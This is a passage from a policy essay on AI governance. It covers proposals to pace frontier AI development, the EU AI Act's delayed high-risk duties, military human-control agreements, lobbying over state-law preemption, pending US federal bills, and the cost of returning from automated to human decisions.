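Elected governments have a better claim than suppliers to decide how a country uses force, but that does not justify punishing a supplier for stating its limits openly before it signs. Losing the contract is an ordinary commercial risk that a supplier can weigh against its principles. Exclusion from other companies' military work is a much larger threat, and Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Other suppliers now have a strong reason not to ask for human control. The Pentagon's fear of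 sudden changes is reasonable, but it could address this with a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice before any update. GSA's draft already includes 30 days' notice of major changes.

The phrase "all lawful uses" also makes the limits on use depend on the law. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite it. If Congress required a person to make each decision to kill and limited the surveillance of Americans, both rules would apply to every supplier's models and to the government itself.

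## Keeping the rules in place under competition and lobbying

Congress could impose the same limits on every American supplier, but foreign suppliers and armies would not be bound by them. Companies that lose money under a rule can also keep lobbying against it long after the public stops paying attention. And once an organisation has dismissed the people who used to make its decisions, it cannot easily go back to relying on them.

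### Rivals that keep going

AI companies faced this problem themselves in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. There is a strong reason for people to keep deciding how to build the next model, because that choice shapes many later ones.

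In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He noted that some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law.

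*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law. Its central proposal, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, is an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version of this wait on itself, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

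Rivals responded unevenly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic's pledge in September and paused training of its most capable models. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The day after Amodei's second essay, Amazon announced a large model that anyone can download and modify.

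According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. Suppose a company leads by 90 days and loses half a day of that lead for each day it waits, because its research continues with older models. A 14-day wait would shorten its lead by a week. A 90-day wait would shorten it by 45 days, so waiting that long for each of two generations of models would eliminate it. If every rival waits equally long, nobody gains or loses ground. In *Call Me A Radical*, Phillips (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as wanting shared standards so that cautious companies are not at a disadvantage.

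Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly argues in Freedom Bunker's report that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulator honest. The proposed law would cover only companies at the frontier, so a small start-up would be exempt, but a growing rival would become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the leading companies.

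Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the main bill then before Congress and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Six weeks later Amodei called for mandatory testing, regulators with the power to block models, and freedom for states to set stricter rules. The second position is much harder to explain as self-interest, but Congress should judge a bill by its text rather than its sponsor's reputation.

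Others think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that people cannot control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A waiting period is useful only if people can learn enough about a model before the period ends. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If so, people will learn less in 90 days about each new generation of models, and the agency will have to keep extending the wait.

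### Common rules, conditional promises and inspection

A common rule best prevents undercutting when it applies to everyone who serves a market, wherever they are based. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that sells in the EU, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, so an American supplier of hiring software gains no advantage there from being based in the US. A French bank also cannot move its French borrowers abroad to escape a rule on loan refusals. Rules on how organisations use AI are therefore less exposed to foreign competition than rules on how companies build it. Exporters are an exception, because a manufacturer that must have people approve its production plans may compete abroad with one that does not have to.

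When nobody can impose a common rule, companies or states can promise to follow one once enough others have joined, so that none of them has to risk going first. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after ratification by at least 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of global emissions.

The earlier example of 20 companies shows how much the threshold matters. Each handover in it earns one company 10 a year and costs each of the 20 companies 1.

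| Companies needed | Each member's result | Each outsider's result | What happens if a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −9 | +1 | The agreement ends and everyone loses 10 |
| 15 | −5 | +5 | The agreement ends and everyone loses 10 |
| 20 | 0 | No outsiders | The agreement ends and everyone loses 10 |

If an agreement needs 15 companies and has exactly 15, no member gains by leaving. But if a 16th joins, any member can leave and be 9 better off while the other 15 carry on. Companies will therefore compete to be the ones outside. Requiring all 20 companies to join solves this problem but lets any one of them block the agreement by refusing.

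A member can also stay in the agreement and cheat, so the others need a way to check. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, modelled partly on the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither has provided the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also thinks a determined company could probably game any requirement for risk reports.

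Competing companies might accept a seeded-error test more readily than a code inspection, because an inspector could see how many planted errors a company's reviewers catch without learning how its model works. The test would not reveal whether the company also runs a secret process without reviewers, so inspectors would still need to check real cases chosen at random.

### Removing the reward for speed

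Regulators can also change how much there is to gain from being fast. Financial economists have studied this in stock markets, where computers race to act on the same news. Suppose the price of a share-index future rises in Chicago. For a few thousandths of a second, a fund that tracks the same index is still on sale in New York at the old price, and the first trader to buy it can make a nearly certain profit.

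Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied brief price gaps between S&P 500 futures traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that tracks the same index. They found that the chance to profit from a gap typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each one barely changed. Traders had to spend more on faster equipment to compete for profits of about $75 million a year from this one pair of products. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used London Stock Exchange data to estimate that such races cost investors about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

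Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and execute them together at fixed intervals, for example every tenth of a second. All the trades in a batch happen at one price, chosen to balance supply and demand. A trader with a lead of three milliseconds benefits from it only when news arrives in the last three milliseconds of the interval, which is 3% of the time. The rest of the time, traders have to compete by offering a better price.

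Human review could benefit from a similar rule. Suppose loan applicants accept the first offer they receive, so a bank that spends two hours on human review loses customers to one whose software answers in seconds. If a regulator required all lenders to release their offers at noon the next day, the slower bank would no longer lose customers because of its review.

The analogy is limited because batching removes only the advantage of speed. The bank would still have to pay its reviewers, and cheaper or more accurate competitors would keep their advantage. Races in stock markets also mostly move money from one trader to another, whereas a faster diagnosis can save a life and a faster loan can prevent an eviction. An exchange has a single clock and can refuse any order that breaks its rules, but no institution has that control over competing hospitals or armies. Even exchanges may prefer continuous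 trading. Taiwan's stock exchange switched to it in March 2020 after matching orders in batches every few seconds.

### The delay to Europe's high-risk rules

Governments that fear falling behind can postpone a rule without repealing it. The EU's duties on high-risk AI, including those on human oversight, were due to apply to hiring and credit-scoring software from 2 August 2026. The law that postponed them took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

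| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in law |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the member states followed on 29 June, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* (2026).

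Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the official reason was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that businesses had worried about the lack of them. Competition also played a part. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules were hurting Europe's position in AI.

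EDRi and other civil-rights groups opposed the change, according to Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026). Job and loan applicants screened by software will have to rely on other laws, such as the GDPR, for 16 more months.

Missing standards are a fair reason to delay detailed technical requirements, because a developer cannot easily prove that its system is accurate enough before anyone has agreed how to measure accuracy. But missing standards are a much weaker reason to delay the duty to give a reviewer training, time and authority, because an employer can do that without a standard. The EU could have kept the original date for that duty. Companies also help to write the standards, so those that want more time have little reason to hurry. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the companies' involvement could also dilute the Act's requirements.

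The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. Under the Act, a private company's system that is already on the market when the duties begin must comply only after a significant change to its design. Suppliers now have 16 more months to put systems on the market before the duties begin. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the new law also clarifies the scope of this exemption.

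A postponement also makes the next deadline less believable. Companies that gambled on a delay to the August 2026 deadline were right, while others had spent money on preparing earlier than they needed to. Suppose being ready on time costs a company €1 million and being caught unprepared costs €3 million. Preparing saves money only if the company thinks the deadline has more than a one-in-three chance of holding.

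### Human control of military decisions

States' fear of falling behind is strongest in war. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed. China wrote in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

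In November 2024 the White House published an earlier, narrower agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his second essay.

Bessent's wording is so broad that an officer who approves a target after 1.2 seconds would count as "involved" in the decision. A written text would need to specify which decisions it covers, what the officer must know and whether the officer can refuse. Verification would also be harder than for nuclear weapons. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit bases and count warheads, but an army can remove a person from a targeting process with a software update.

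The promise will become harder to keep as the technology improves. If AI aims faster and more accurately than soldiers, an army that waits for human approval may lose battles to one that doesn't. An agreement is therefore more likely to last if it covers decisions that leave time to think, such as launching nuclear weapons, starting a campaign or deciding what kinds of target a weapon may attack. Both sides also have reason to fear a machine's mistakes in these decisions, even if they are rare.

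United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. States asked a group of government experts, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to draft elements of an instrument and to finish, if possible, before the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text, and its mandate leaves open whether the instrument should be legally binding. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for additional consultations in New York. A majority in the Assembly can continue the discussions, but it cannot bind the states that are building the weapons.

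### Lobbying and the override of state laws

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups with more at stake in total. Suppose a rule requiring human review would cost ten companies $50 million each, or $500 million in total, and benefit 200 million people by $5 each, or $1 billion in total. Each company would have good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while each person who benefits would have little reason to spend even a day defending it.

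AI companies and investors now spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, among others, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It favours one national set of rules over separate state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes an analysis that predicts spending in 2028 will far exceed that in the 2026 midterms.

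Much of the lobbying has concerned preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes a Senate version that would have made states accept the ban on regulation to receive certain broadband funding. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government opposes these laws because it is concerned that regulation would slow AI development.

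In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower override that would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, two technology trade associations supported the draft, while critics of the override included Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

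*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft would have left alone state rules on how organisations use AI. California's SB 947, which regulates employers, would therefore probably have survived. Broader proposals are a greater threat to such laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws.

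Public-interest groups have reduced Olson's problem by acting together. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal law that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). By December, all three main bills in Congress left stronger state laws in place. This kind of federal minimum also makes lobbying more expensive, because a company that wants weaker rules must win in Congress and then in every state with stricter ones.

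Lobbying can still succeed by changing what a law contains. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. California's replacement law has applied since January 2026, New York's law starts in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. A duty to publish a safety plan costs a company much less than a duty to pay for harm, so it changes the company's incentives less.

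### What voters say they want

Many voters favour regulation, though few poll questions cover who should make decisions. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. After the November 2026 elections, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills.

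In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Americans opposed employers using AI to make final hiring decisions, and 7% favoured it. In the same survey, 47% expected AI to do better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and 15% expected it to do worse. Many people therefore seem to want a person to decide even where they expect AI to be more consistent. Pew didn't tell respondents that AI would choose better employees or what human review would cost, so their opposition might weaken if they knew.

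### The federal bills in December 2026

Three bills to regulate frontier AI are before Congress or in draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
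| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Main requirement | Audits and disclosure, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use or release |
| Effect on the developer's incentives | Makes it costlier to hide a problem | Delays income from a model until it passes | Makes the developer pay for some external harm and can limit the gain from speed |

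The FRONTIER Act changes incentives least, because an audit without a standard to meet mainly affects a developer's reputation. The July version let the government restrict development only if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the revision would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement.

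The MONITOR Act would give developers a strong financial reason to pass their tests. But a licence tied to release has less effect on models a company keeps for its own research. A developer could postpone the release and still use the model to build its successor.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to protecting people's authority. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models improve and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The centre could use these powers even if AI became better than people at research. Officials would still have to define "meaningful" so that a person's signature alone did not count as oversight. Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, which gives developers a reason to automate as much research as they can before then.

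Penalties are hard to set for companies of such different sizes. A related proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would fine developers up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The smallest company it covers earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, which is less than the maximum ordinary fine. A company earning $50 billion a year would lose about 1.5% of its daily revenue to that fine, or 15% for defying an emergency order.

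Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump has called claims that AI will take over the world a "hoax" and prefers a voluntary accord that the heads of the main AI companies signed in September. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. With every member voting, Democrats would need at least 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, but the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

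All these bills regulate the companies that build frontier models. None would require an insurer to read a patient's file or an employer to look at more than a score, so they would supplement laws such as SB 947, not replace them.

### The cost of going back

A system that people depend on can be hard to reform even after its failures are public. In Britain, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office still ran its branches on Horizon in 2025 because it had not managed to replace it.

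The Netherlands found it much easier to go back. Most Dutch voters used voting machines in 2006, when campaigners showed on television how to tamper with them. The government withdrew its approval of the machines and by 2008 had decided to return to pencil and paper. The country still had the skill it needed because almost any adult can count ballots, but learning to judge a benefits claim or a loan application takes much longer.

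An organisation can reduce the cost of returning to human decisions by keeping a trained team and a working manual process. Suppose a benefits agency spends $4 million a year on such a team. If the software failed, returning to human decisions would cost $20 million with the team and $120 million without it. Keeping the team saves money on average if the chance of such a failure is above 4% a year.

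The team becomes harder to justify as the system becomes more reliable. If the chance of failure falls to 1%, the team saves the agency an average of only $1 million a year, and a finance ministry will want to cut it. But suppose a failure without the team would also cost claimants $500 million in missed payments while the agency trained new staff. Including that loss raises the team's value to $6 million a year, and the agency should keep it. A legislature can make the agency account for claimants' losses by requiring a minimum number of trained staff and a yearly exercise with the software switched off.

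Several agencies could share one team to save money, provided they used different software. If they all relied on the same model, a single defect could mean they all needed the team in the same week.
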